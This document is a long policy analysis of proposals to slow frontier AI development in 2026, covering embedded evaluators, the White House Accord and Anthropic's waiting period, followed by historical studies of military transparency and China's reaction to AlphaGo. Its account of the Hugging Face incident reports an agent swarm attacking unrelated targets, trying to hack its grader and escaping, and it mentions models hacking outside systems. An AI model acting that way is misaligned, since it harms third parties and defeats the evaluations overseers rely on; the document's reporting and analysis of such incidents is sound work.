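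Rivals only need to learn of the failure to start such a pause. The developer could email them or announce it publicly, or a single auditor that tested several companies' models could notify them all. Checking that everyone has stopped is harder. Alaga and Schuett suggested whistleblower programmes, or a third party with the right to read documents, interview employees and attend meetings. Without these, the voluntary version of the scheme depends on goodwill.

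At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. Amodei said there that he would also prefer a slower pace, but that geopolitical rivals made an enforceable agreement very hard to reach. He thought he and Hassabis could agree on a slower pace between themselves if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China. In an essay that month, he still called substantially slowing AI untenable, because authoritarian countries would keep going.

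### The employees' statement

In the joint statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of frontier developers asked the US government to back an international effort to build "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, when Stan (2026) reported its release in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The count reached 1,171 within about a day, and IFP put it at over 1,300 in August.

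The signatories wanted there to be an option to slow down, since each company and country is under pressure not to do so alone. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei and Pachocki signed, as did the chief scientist of Meta AI and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the statement.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the statement helped create common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too. An OpenAI researcher who privately wanted the option of slowing down could now see that Anthropic's chief executive wanted it as well. That makes it easier to speak up, but neither company learns from it what the other is doing.

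### Amodei's plan

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Under his proposal, they would keep training but take enough time to align and safeguard each model and for outsiders to confirm that they had. In 2023, a slowdown had made little sense to him because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

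One of Amodei's two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The other was the Hugging Face incident, which involved a swarm of OpenAI's agents. By his account, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack into the grader that scored their work. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable, equally misaligned swarm could take over computers across the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

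His plan had three steps. Anthropic would let evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did. Frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments. Those governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance. Only the last two steps are conditional slowdowns.

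At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, admit embedded evaluators and disclose serious incidents, and the government could block dangerous training or releases. He also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the waiting period on behalf of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project.

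| Proposal | When developers slow down | What others would have to see |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing, 2023 | A model fails a test for dangerous capabilities | The test result, and whether each developer has stopped similar work |
| Hassabis at Davos, January 2026 | Every other company and country pauses | All frontier development, including foreign and secret projects |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Left open | Left open, because the tools don't exist yet |
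| Amodei's agreement between companies, September 2026 | Companies in democratic countries accept common limits | Each company's safety practices and rate of progress |
| Amodei's waiting period, November 2026 | A company finishes a significantly more capable model | When training ended, and which models do capability research |

The waiting period is probably the easiest of these to check, because an evaluator could compare a date with records of which models the research agents ran on. But a company could avoid it by improving its model in many small steps, none of them significant enough to start the waiting period.

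### How embedded evaluators work

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access to a developer's internal work. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model.

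Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic wants evaluators to see what it can't publish, such as details of its computing and training, and then share their conclusions.

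*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explained that METR reports to the public and that Anthropic can't veto its conclusions. Anthropic can still make METR leave out confidential information, but METR may disclose that it did so and whether its findings depended on it. METR's November assessment of acceleration included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A rival can read METR's conclusions about Anthropic's speed, but has to trust METR for much of the reasoning.

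Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November it announced agreements with four assessors, whose terms Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, went through:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are checking whether training encourages models to subvert safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice.
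- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks.
- Transluce, another AI evaluation group, is spending six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the deal. Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but thought their restricted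 access fell short of Altman's pledge.

None of OpenAI's assessors was assigned to measure how fast its research is going. Anthropic therefore has no outside estimate of OpenAI's acceleration, though OpenAI can read one of Anthropic's. OpenAI could still be tempted to cheat on a joint slowdown, and reports from pilots lasting weeks or months might come too late to deter it. But METR now works with both companies, so it could act as the shared auditor that Alaga and Schuett had in mind if both let it pass on warnings.

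Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company like Anthropic. Gyges (2026) pointed out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. METR refuses cash from the companies it assesses but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority.

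Gyges wrote before METR published its November reports. In one of them, METR disclosed that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold months earlier, which an evaluator anxious to please the company might have left out. The objection about authority still stands, because METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't order it to stop.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose name uses his preferred term for AI. Executives of six companies signed it with him: OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, xAI and Meta. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An external auditor or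 evaluator independently assesses the controls. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. None of the four layers limits how fast they develop AI. The reports go to a company's own directors, so a rival would learn little about whether others were slowing down.

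Google and xAI committed to outside assessment by signing the accord, but not to employee-like access or a waiting period. OpenAI presented its four pilots as fulfilling the accord. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

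### What Anthropic did alone

Anthropic has also adopted an experimental waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model to improve the capabilities of later ones. It also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. In its October prospectus, Anthropic had suggested that it would slow down only if the rest of the industry did, so the delay went a little further than investors might have expected.

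The 14 days are about a fifth of what Amodei wants the law to require. Suppose a new model would make research 20% faster. A company that has to keep using the old model for 14 days misses out on 2.8 days of work at the old speed, which would take about 2.3 days to make up at the new speed. After a 75-day wait, catching up would take 12.5 days at the new speed. The delay recurs with each new model, and it is longer when the new model is a bigger improvement.

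Lifland estimated the effects with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, assuming that the waiting periods apply to every small improvement.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These are medians with wide ranges around them. By the same model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues during the delay. Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both may be right, because Anthropic could lose its place in the race over six weeks even if the delay barely changes when somebody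 builds dangerous AI.

### Whether disclosure caused the change

Amodei went from calling a slowdown untenable to calling for one in about eight months. Published figures on research acceleration could have contributed to this change, but so could the Hugging Face incident.

Anthropic had published its figures by July, and the employees' statement came out on 28 July. Axios dated the agents' escape to August. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development. On 6 September it released its own acceleration figures, and within a week Amodei published his essay and Altman made his pledge. The accord followed on 29 September. On 6 August, the magazine that carried Mascellino's report was already listing OpenAI among companies that had disclosed an AI exploit, so the statement and the escape may have been closer together than these dates suggest.

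The security incident can't explain the whole change. The employees wrote that companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to control. They didn't mention a security incident. Anthropic had also been moving towards outside scrutiny before August. In June, Amodei explained that the company had at first favoured transparency rules because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* went further, calling for independent evaluators to publish reviews of developers' risk reports.

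The accord owes a good deal to disclosure, mostly of accidents. Basu described it as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures. Under one provision, models should not hack other systems, and three of the companies that signed had recently disclosed incidents of that kind. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

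Amodei gave both acceleration and the incident as reasons. He knew without published figures that Anthropic was speeding up, and many of the employees who signed the statement also had an inside view. Acceleration itself probably changed their minds more than its disclosure did. But Amodei knew less about his rivals, and he linked to Pachocki's essay when he wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry. OpenAI's openness gave him public evidence that the problem was shared, which anyone arguing for a joint slowdown needs. He said that no incident prompted the pretraining delay, but he didn't connect the delay to any published figure either.

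### China

The AI Futures Project mainly objects that an American slowdown would be too short to matter much. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that America was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international deal. If the talks failed, he would have American companies resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

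Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants to try to coordinate with China while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with him that America has other ways to hold China back, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

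Amodei hoped to gain a year or two for safety research, but he also wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A purely domestic slowdown could use up that whole lead before gaining that much time, unless chip restrictions slowed China too. Even so, domestic rules may be a sensible place to start, as AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested in August.

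### Incumbents and antitrust law

Other critics suspect that rules on frontier AI protect established AI companies. Amodei has replied that the laws Anthropic supports spare small developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, for example, apply some of their requirements only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. But Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether such exemptions free them from the regulatory burden.

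A waiting period would set the leaders back most at first, because they have the best models to do research with. It could still help them if a newcomer reached the frontier and was improving faster, since the newcomer would also have to wait. Embedded evaluators are also a bigger burden for a company with 200 employees than for one with thousands.

An agreement between the leaders to develop models more slowly could run into American antitrust law, which restricts deals in which competitors limit what they produce. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from cooperating even when cooperation is clearly beneficial. Amodei conceded in September that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

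Companies could avoid part of the problem by reporting to an auditor instead of to each other, as Alaga and Schuett suggested in 2023. The auditor could tell each company whether the others were complying without revealing their plans. A law that imposed the same waiting period on everyone would avoid more of the problem, because the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything. This helps explain why Amodei turned towards legislation in November, although his plan therefore depends on Congress.

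### Sincerity

Companies may privately oppose the rules they publicly ask for. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, as Axios reported. In early September, OpenAI also had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents, though its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, said he wanted one.

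Anthropic's delay drew suspicion too. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and was about to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another thought an employee would expose a fake pause, and a third thought Anthropic would not sacrifice its reputation for so small a gain. A fourth pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

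Outsiders can't tell from an announcement whether a company has paused for safety or is in a normal gap between training runs. An evaluator inside Anthropic could find out when the company had planned to start pretraining and what it did with the chips instead. Rivals deciding whether to match the delay would need to know both.

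## When military transparency has calmed or inflamed rivalries

States have been deciding what to reveal to their rivals for much longer than AI companies have. Scholars who study what states disclose about their weapons have found no single rule. Openness has ended some arms scares and started others, because the same fact may calm a frightened rival, alarm a confident one, or show an aggressive one where to strike.

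### Why openness should help

The case for openness starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to make itself safer make others less safe and prompt them to respond. The political scientist Robert Jervis developed the idea in the 1970s. A country that builds missiles only for defence can still frighten its neighbour into building more, even if neither wants a war.

*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) models how such fear spreads between two leaders who must simultaneously choose to be aggressive or peaceful. Each knows how much he would lose by being aggressive, but not how much the other would. Suppose this loss varies evenly between 0 and 10, and aggression against a peaceful rival also brings a gain of 1. Only one leader in ten would then attack a rival he knew to be peaceful. But if a peaceful leader who meets aggression loses 8, a third of leaders choose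 aggression. If he loses 9, half do, and if he loses 10, all do. The few who would attack a peaceful rival frighten leaders who are nearly as willing to attack, those leaders frighten the next group, and so on. Two leaders could avoid this spiral if they could see that they both preferred peace.

James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* gave another reason for openness. War destroys lives and wealth, so two states that agreed on how it would end could both do better by settling on similar terms without fighting. According to Lindley's *Promoting Peace with Information* (2006), scholars in this tradition think states miss such bargains for lack of information about each other's strength and resolve, often because each has hidden or exaggerated its own.

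Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. The first thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, so it won't accept less than 60. The second thinks the first has only a 40% chance, so it won't give up more than 50, and they fight. If both knew that the chance was 50%, any division that gave the first state between 40 and 60 would be better for both than war. They can't easily fix the problem by talking, since both gain from sounding strong, but a satellite photograph is harder to dismiss than a rival's claims.

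### How openness can make a crisis worse

In 1999 the political scientists Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord tested the optimistic view that transparency calms rivalries on seven crises, from the War of 1812 to the Sino-Soviet border dispute of 1969. Neither side wanted war in any of them, but four led to war. The Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information*, a summary of their article, reports that openness often made matters worse. Finel and Lord could not tell how openness affected the First World War, and in one crisis secrecy seemed to help ease tensions.

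Before the 1967 war, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, could follow Israeli politics in detail. The press focused on the most belligerent Israeli leaders but also reported that Israelis disagreed about how to respond. Nasser could find support in this coverage for what he already believed, and concluded that he could safely prolong the crisis for political gain. In 1898, when Britain and France were competing for the Upper Nile, newspapers in both countries emphasized threats and played down conciliatory statements. Officials kept talking in secret, and France eventually accepted a humiliating defeat.

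These cases show that a flood of accurate reports can mislead, but seven crises can't show how often openness does more harm than good. A study of crises also leaves out any that openness prevented. Lord herself later wrote that transparency was, on balance, good for international politics but unlikely to be an easy route to peace.

Even a single, perfectly reliable report can do harm. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that may be developing weapons of mass destruction and a big power that may attack it. In a simpler version from 2011, the small power doesn't know whether the big power is greedy and would attack a weak country, or fearful and would attack a dangerous one.

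Suppose the greedy type attacks if it thinks the small power is less than 30% likely to be armed, and the fearful type attacks if it thinks the likelihood is above 50%. A small power that invests just enough to have a 30% chance of becoming armed, and refuses all inspections, is safe from both. If inspectors reveal whether it is armed, the fearful type attacks an armed country and the greedy type attacks an unarmed one. The small power may therefore invest more heavily, hoping at least to deter the greedy type. In the 2008 model, full disclosure leads it to always invest, while ambiguity can lead it to invest less often and leave both countries better off.

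This works only if weapons are neither too cheap nor too expensive. A small power won't build very expensive weapons even under inspection, and it will build very cheap ones with or without it. Ambiguity also leads to mistakes, because a big power may attack a country it would have left alone had it known the country was armed. The model is therefore a reason to ask what a state would do if it could no longer bluff, not a general argument against inspections.

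### Inspections that reveal too much

States rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though arms races are expensive for everyone. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argued that states often refuse inspections because inspectors checking compliance would also see things that could help an enemy. They considered fear of secret cheating an incomplete explanation for the lack of agreements, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in.

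In their model, one state could arm and a rival could respond by attacking or by arming too. Under a deal, the first state doesn't arm, and the rival rewards it with a better settlement of their disputes. Cheating in secret doesn't pay if

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period, τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded, and k is the attempt's cost. G is how much more the cheating side would get if it succeeded than if the deal collapsed. S is the largest reward the rival can offer for compliance. The discount factor δ is slightly below 1 because later payoffs count for less.

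Suppose λ is 0.2, S is 2, G is 7, k is 0.1 and δ is 0.95. The rival must then have at least a 56% chance of detecting an attempt to arm in each period. This minimum is higher if the state could arm faster, and when λ is 0.3, detection must be almost certain.

Coe and Vaynman called this minimum the transparency requirement. The security requirement sets a maximum, because a rival that learns too much may prefer to use the information rather than keep the deal. In the same example, the disputed issues are worth 20 in total, and conflict is worth 10 to the inspecting state and 8 to the other. By the paper's formula, the deal fails if what the inspectors learn raises the value of conflict to their state above about 10.7. If inspections thorough enough to deter cheating would raise it to 11, no agreement is possible. If inspections revealed nothing useful in a conflict, the two sides could always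 agree, because they could add inspectors until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

The tradeoff is worst for weapons that are small, quick to make or hard to tell from civilian technology, because they require the most intrusive searches. Coe and Vaynman expected warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons. Secretive countries also have more to lose from an inspection than countries whose newspapers already report on the army and the economy.

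### Iraq, warships and missiles

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but the United States could not confirm this from outside. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the Gulf War, and outsiders discovered some of the rest only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. A convincing inspection would have covered Saddam's palaces and his Special Security Office, which guarded him and had concealed the weapons programmes. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq obstructed searches mostly at such sites, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

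Baliga and Sjöström explained the same behaviour differently, citing evidence that Saddam refused to remove all doubt about his weapons because he thought the truth would embolden his enemies. Coe and Vaynman rejected the common version of this theory, that he was trying to deter Iran. They relied on recordings of meetings where Iraqi officials discussed the danger inspections posed to the regime. Either motive would lead a ruler to resist inspectors, but the recordings and the pattern of obstruction better support the explanation that he feared the inspections themselves.

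Coe and Vaynman concluded that without the tradeoff, Iraq would have accepted inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. That is harder to believe, since Lindley thought the last team of inspectors was unlikely to change the Bush administration's course, whatever it did.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them without inspections. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections because its military stocks had run dangerously low. Exposing this weakness could have helped an enemy, and the First Lord of the Admiralty feared that revealing the "bareness of the cupboard" would also make France doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

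In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over intermediate-range missiles, which travelled on mobile launchers that satellites could miss. The first American proposal would have let inspectors go anywhere at any time. Soviet leaders refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept it either. The two sides later agreed to narrower inspections, including a sensor at one factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of others. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence. These changes led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

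The three sets of arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but other obstacles also mattered, so the tradeoff didn't necessarily cause all of that spending. Coe and Vaynman credited satellites with making the first strategic arms agreement possible in 1972. Lindley agreed that satellites were necessary but added that the Soviet Union had by then caught up with the United States, so neither side had to accept permanent inferiority. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that the uncertainty created by a new leader or by social unrest can itself make arms control possible.

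Coe and Vaynman suggested that a third party could ease the tradeoff by inspecting a state and telling its rival only whether it was complying. Both sides would have to trust the inspector to report violations and keep everything else secret, and the CIA's use of inspection teams in Iraq shows how a rival can betray that trust.

### Which capabilities states reveal

States also reveal weapons without any agreement, usually to impress a rival. But some weapons lose much of their value once a rival knows about them and can develop a defence. Green and Long argued in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal such a capability if they could achieve the same effect another way and if they doubt that the rival can counter it. For instance, a navy with two ways of tracking enemy submarines can reveal one and still rely on the other, but a navy with a single method that the enemy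 could easily counter should keep it secret, even though its rival will then underestimate its strength.

A state also has to consider who else will see what it reveals. David Allison and Stephen Herzog responded to the article in *Correspondence* (2020), an exchange with Green and Long about the risk that such technologies will spread.

Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes how governments sometimes reveal part of a capability so that rivals will overreact and waste money on defences against something they don't fully understand. The weapons a government shows off are therefore a poor sample of the ones it has. A rival may exaggerate the threat if it assumes they are typical, or miss a real advance if it dismisses them as theatre.

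### Sputnik and the missile gap

On 4 October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which weighed about 84 kilograms. Amateurs around the world could pick up its radio signal. The rocket was a version of the first intercontinental ballistic missile, so the launch suggested that Soviet nuclear weapons would soon be able to reach American cities. Within a month, the Soviet Union launched a second satellite, which weighed about 500 kilograms. In December, the first American attempt to launch a satellite exploded on the launch pad.

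After Sputnik, Congress more than tripled the National Science Foundation's budget, from $40 million in 1958 to $134 million in 1959, and approved roughly $1 billion over four years for education in science, mathematics and languages. The government also set up NASA and a new agency for advanced military research. By 1966 NASA was spending $5.9 billion a year, about 4.4% of the federal budget. Sputnik doesn't account for all of this growth, because most of it came after Kennedy decided in 1961 to send astronauts to the Moon.

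Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union could build a powerful rocket, but not how many missiles it had. In August 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. Politicians, including Kennedy, accused President Eisenhower of allowing a "missile gap" to open. Eisenhower had reason to doubt the gap existed, because U-2 spy planes had been photographing parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding a large missile force. But the flights were secret, so he could not show the public the photographs.

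In August 1960, the first successful American spy satellite photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By September 1961, with more photographs and other intelligence, analysts who had once thought 500 Soviet missile launchers possible had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25. The true number of operational missiles was probably four, and the missile gap was in America's favour.

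The photographs ended the American scare, but the arms race continued, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The news was much less comforting in Moscow, where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the American deputy defence secretary, announced that the United States could do at least as much damage after a Soviet attack as the Soviet Union could by striking first.

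Khrushchev had been using a bluff in place of expensive missiles, much as the small power does in Baliga and Sjöström's model. A year after the Americans exposed the bluff, he placed shorter-range missiles in Cuba. Many historians think he did this partly to make up for the weakness they had revealed, although he also wanted to protect Cuba from invasion. The facts that reassured the Americans also gave Khrushchev a reason to take risks.

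### Security regimes and Open Skies

Lindley studied transparency in security regimes, institutions through which states cooperate to prevent war. He examined four United Nations peacekeeping missions and five crises handled by the Concert of Europe, a nineteenth-century forum of the great powers.

In the Concert of Europe, information was useful mainly when states used it to threaten each other. During a dispute over Poland and Saxony in January 1815, Austria, Britain and France signed a secret treaty against Russia and Prussia. Britain's foreign minister revealed the treaty to the tsar the next day, and Russia made Prussia back down. Lindley found that greater openness helped end two of the Concert's first five crises peacefully and led to peaceful standoffs in two more, but it also raised tensions at several points.

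Peacekeepers were better at calming people when little reliable information was available. Before Cambodia's 1993 election, some voters believed the pencils in polling stations contained radio beacons that would reveal their choices. The UN's radio station answered such rumours, and turnout reached 90%. In Cyprus, each side was so suspicious of the other that UN reports about military construction often reassured no one. On the Golan Heights, Israel and Syria already knew a great deal about each other, so inspectors had little to add. The Cambodian success is weak evidence about arms races, because the UN was correcting rumours among voters rather than persuading rival armies.

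Open Skies, under which countries let each other photograph their territory from the air, is a closer test. Eisenhower proposed it to the Soviet Union in July 1955 to reduce fears of surprise attack. Some American officials also saw an advantage for the United States, because the Soviet Union was much harder to spy on. Soviet leaders rejected the offer as an espionage plot. Both governments had a point, because the flights could make war less likely while helping the Americans more than the Soviets.

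President George H. W. Bush revived the Open Skies proposal in 1989, and members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed a treaty in 1992 allowing surveillance flights over each other's territory. The treaty limited the quality of the cameras and gave every member access to the photographs. Countries received 72 hours' notice of a flight, which was enough time to hide a secret aircraft but not an army. Russia was fighting in Chechnya and did not want to reveal how far its forces had declined. It delayed ratification partly for these reasons, so the treaty took effect only in 2002.

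Lindley found little evidence that flights under the Open Skies Treaty changed anyone's assessment of a threat. Richer members already had satellites, and relations between the United States and Russia had improved for other reasons. The flights did not prevent relations from worsening again. The United States left the treaty in November 2020, citing Russian restrictions on some flights, and Russia left in December 2021, two months before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

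The clearest success was a smaller agreement between Hungary and Romania. In March 1990, almost 20,000 ethnic Hungarians and Romanians had clashed in Transylvania, a region that both countries had ruled. Their governments settled the main points in three days of talks in 1991 and allowed each other four observation flights a year. Officials who worked on Open Skies credited the flights with calming both publics, and newspapers were still covering them favorably in 1996. But both governments already wanted to reduce tensions, so the flights probably helped a reconciliation that had begun before them.

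### What separates calming disclosures from alarming ones

A disclosure is most likely to calm a rival if the truth is less frightening than what the rival already believes. Satellite photographs calmed Washington because analysts had greatly overestimated the Soviet missile force. Sputnik had the opposite effect because many Americans had assumed their own country was ahead. In 2003, international inspectors found that Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz was much larger than expected, and the discovery increased suspicion of the whole programme.

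Information that reassures one side can still be dangerous if it exposes a weakness on the other. The sensor at the Soviet missile factory avoided this problem because it showed only whether a missile was of the banned type. But inspectors searching Saddam's palaces for weapons would also have learned how to reach him.

It also matters whether both sides see the same facts. Hungarian and Romanian politicians could point to flights that both publics had read about. Eisenhower had reasons to be calm about Soviet missiles, but he could not share them with voters who had heard Sputnik on the radio. Shared facts don't guarantee agreement, as Cyprus shows, but they make it harder for politicians to exaggerate.

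Finally, rivals need time and a way to respond before an alarming report leads to action. The 1972 arms agreement created a commission where American and Soviet officials could discuss suspected violations in private, and by 1978 it had resolved six of the eight issues the United States had raised. Baliga and Sjöström found that even messages that senders lose nothing by sending can make peace almost certain, if genuine aggressors are rare enough. In July 1914, Russia assured Germany that it was not the target of Russia's mobilisation. But Germany's war plan required it to defeat France within six weeks, before Russia had fully mobilised, so Germany could have lost the war by waiting to find out whether the assurance was true.

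## How China has responded to visible American AI advances

China has watched ten years of visible American progress in AI, so its record is the most direct evidence of how a rival state reacts to such progress. The Chinese government and companies responded to most of the big advances, but usually by speeding up or promoting work they had already begun. Companies tried to match the latest American product as soon as they could, while the government moved more slowly and spread its support across the economy.

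### AlphaGo and the national AI plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the Chinese game of Go, by four games to one. Searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's main search engine, hit their high for the year just afterwards. In April, Chinese military thinkers held a workshop on what the match meant for command decisions. Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) reports that two professors who advised on China's national AI plan called the victory a "Sputnik moment" that made officials reconsider their strategy at once.

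The State Council, China's cabinet, published that plan on 20 July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives its targets:

| Year | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep up with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Be the world's main centre of AI innovation | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

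These are targets for the industry's output, not government budgets. A research firm estimated the core industry's 2017 output at about 15 billion yuan, so the first target required a tenfold rise in three years.

Much of the effort had begun before the AlphaGo match. The government had listed AI as the eleventh item in its 2015 "Internet Plus" policy, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy*. In May 2016, two months after AlphaGo's victory, it issued a three-year AI plan to carry out that policy. The plan, which Georgetown's CSET translated as *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, supported smart homes, self-driving cars and robots, and officials hoped for a market worth around 100 billion yuan by 2018. Private money was also arriving, and between 2014 and 2016 China gained more AI companies and more AI investment than in all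 earlier years together.

The government's choice of research megaprojects, which receive substantial funding, is a better test of what AlphaGo changed. In August 2016, five months after the match, the government announced 15 megaprojects, none of them on AI, according to The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018). Ding dates the addition of "AI 2.0" to February 2017, while The Diplomat reports that the science ministry announced it in May. *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, a Chinese paper on the idea, cited AlphaGo's win among the breakthroughs that had raised expectations. AlphaGo therefore probably helped get AI onto the list, but more slowly than the comparison with Sputnik suggests.

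American policy documents may have mattered as much. In October 2016 the Obama administration released the first of three reports on AI, and Baidu searches for the subject jumped again. Some analysts noticed similarities between those reports and the Chinese plan. The State Council justified the plan by citing other governments' AI strategies, the needs of the economy and an ageing population, without naming any particular AI system. Ding thought China might be using American strategy as a template, but warned that Americans may wrongly assume Chinese officials interpret events the way Americans do.

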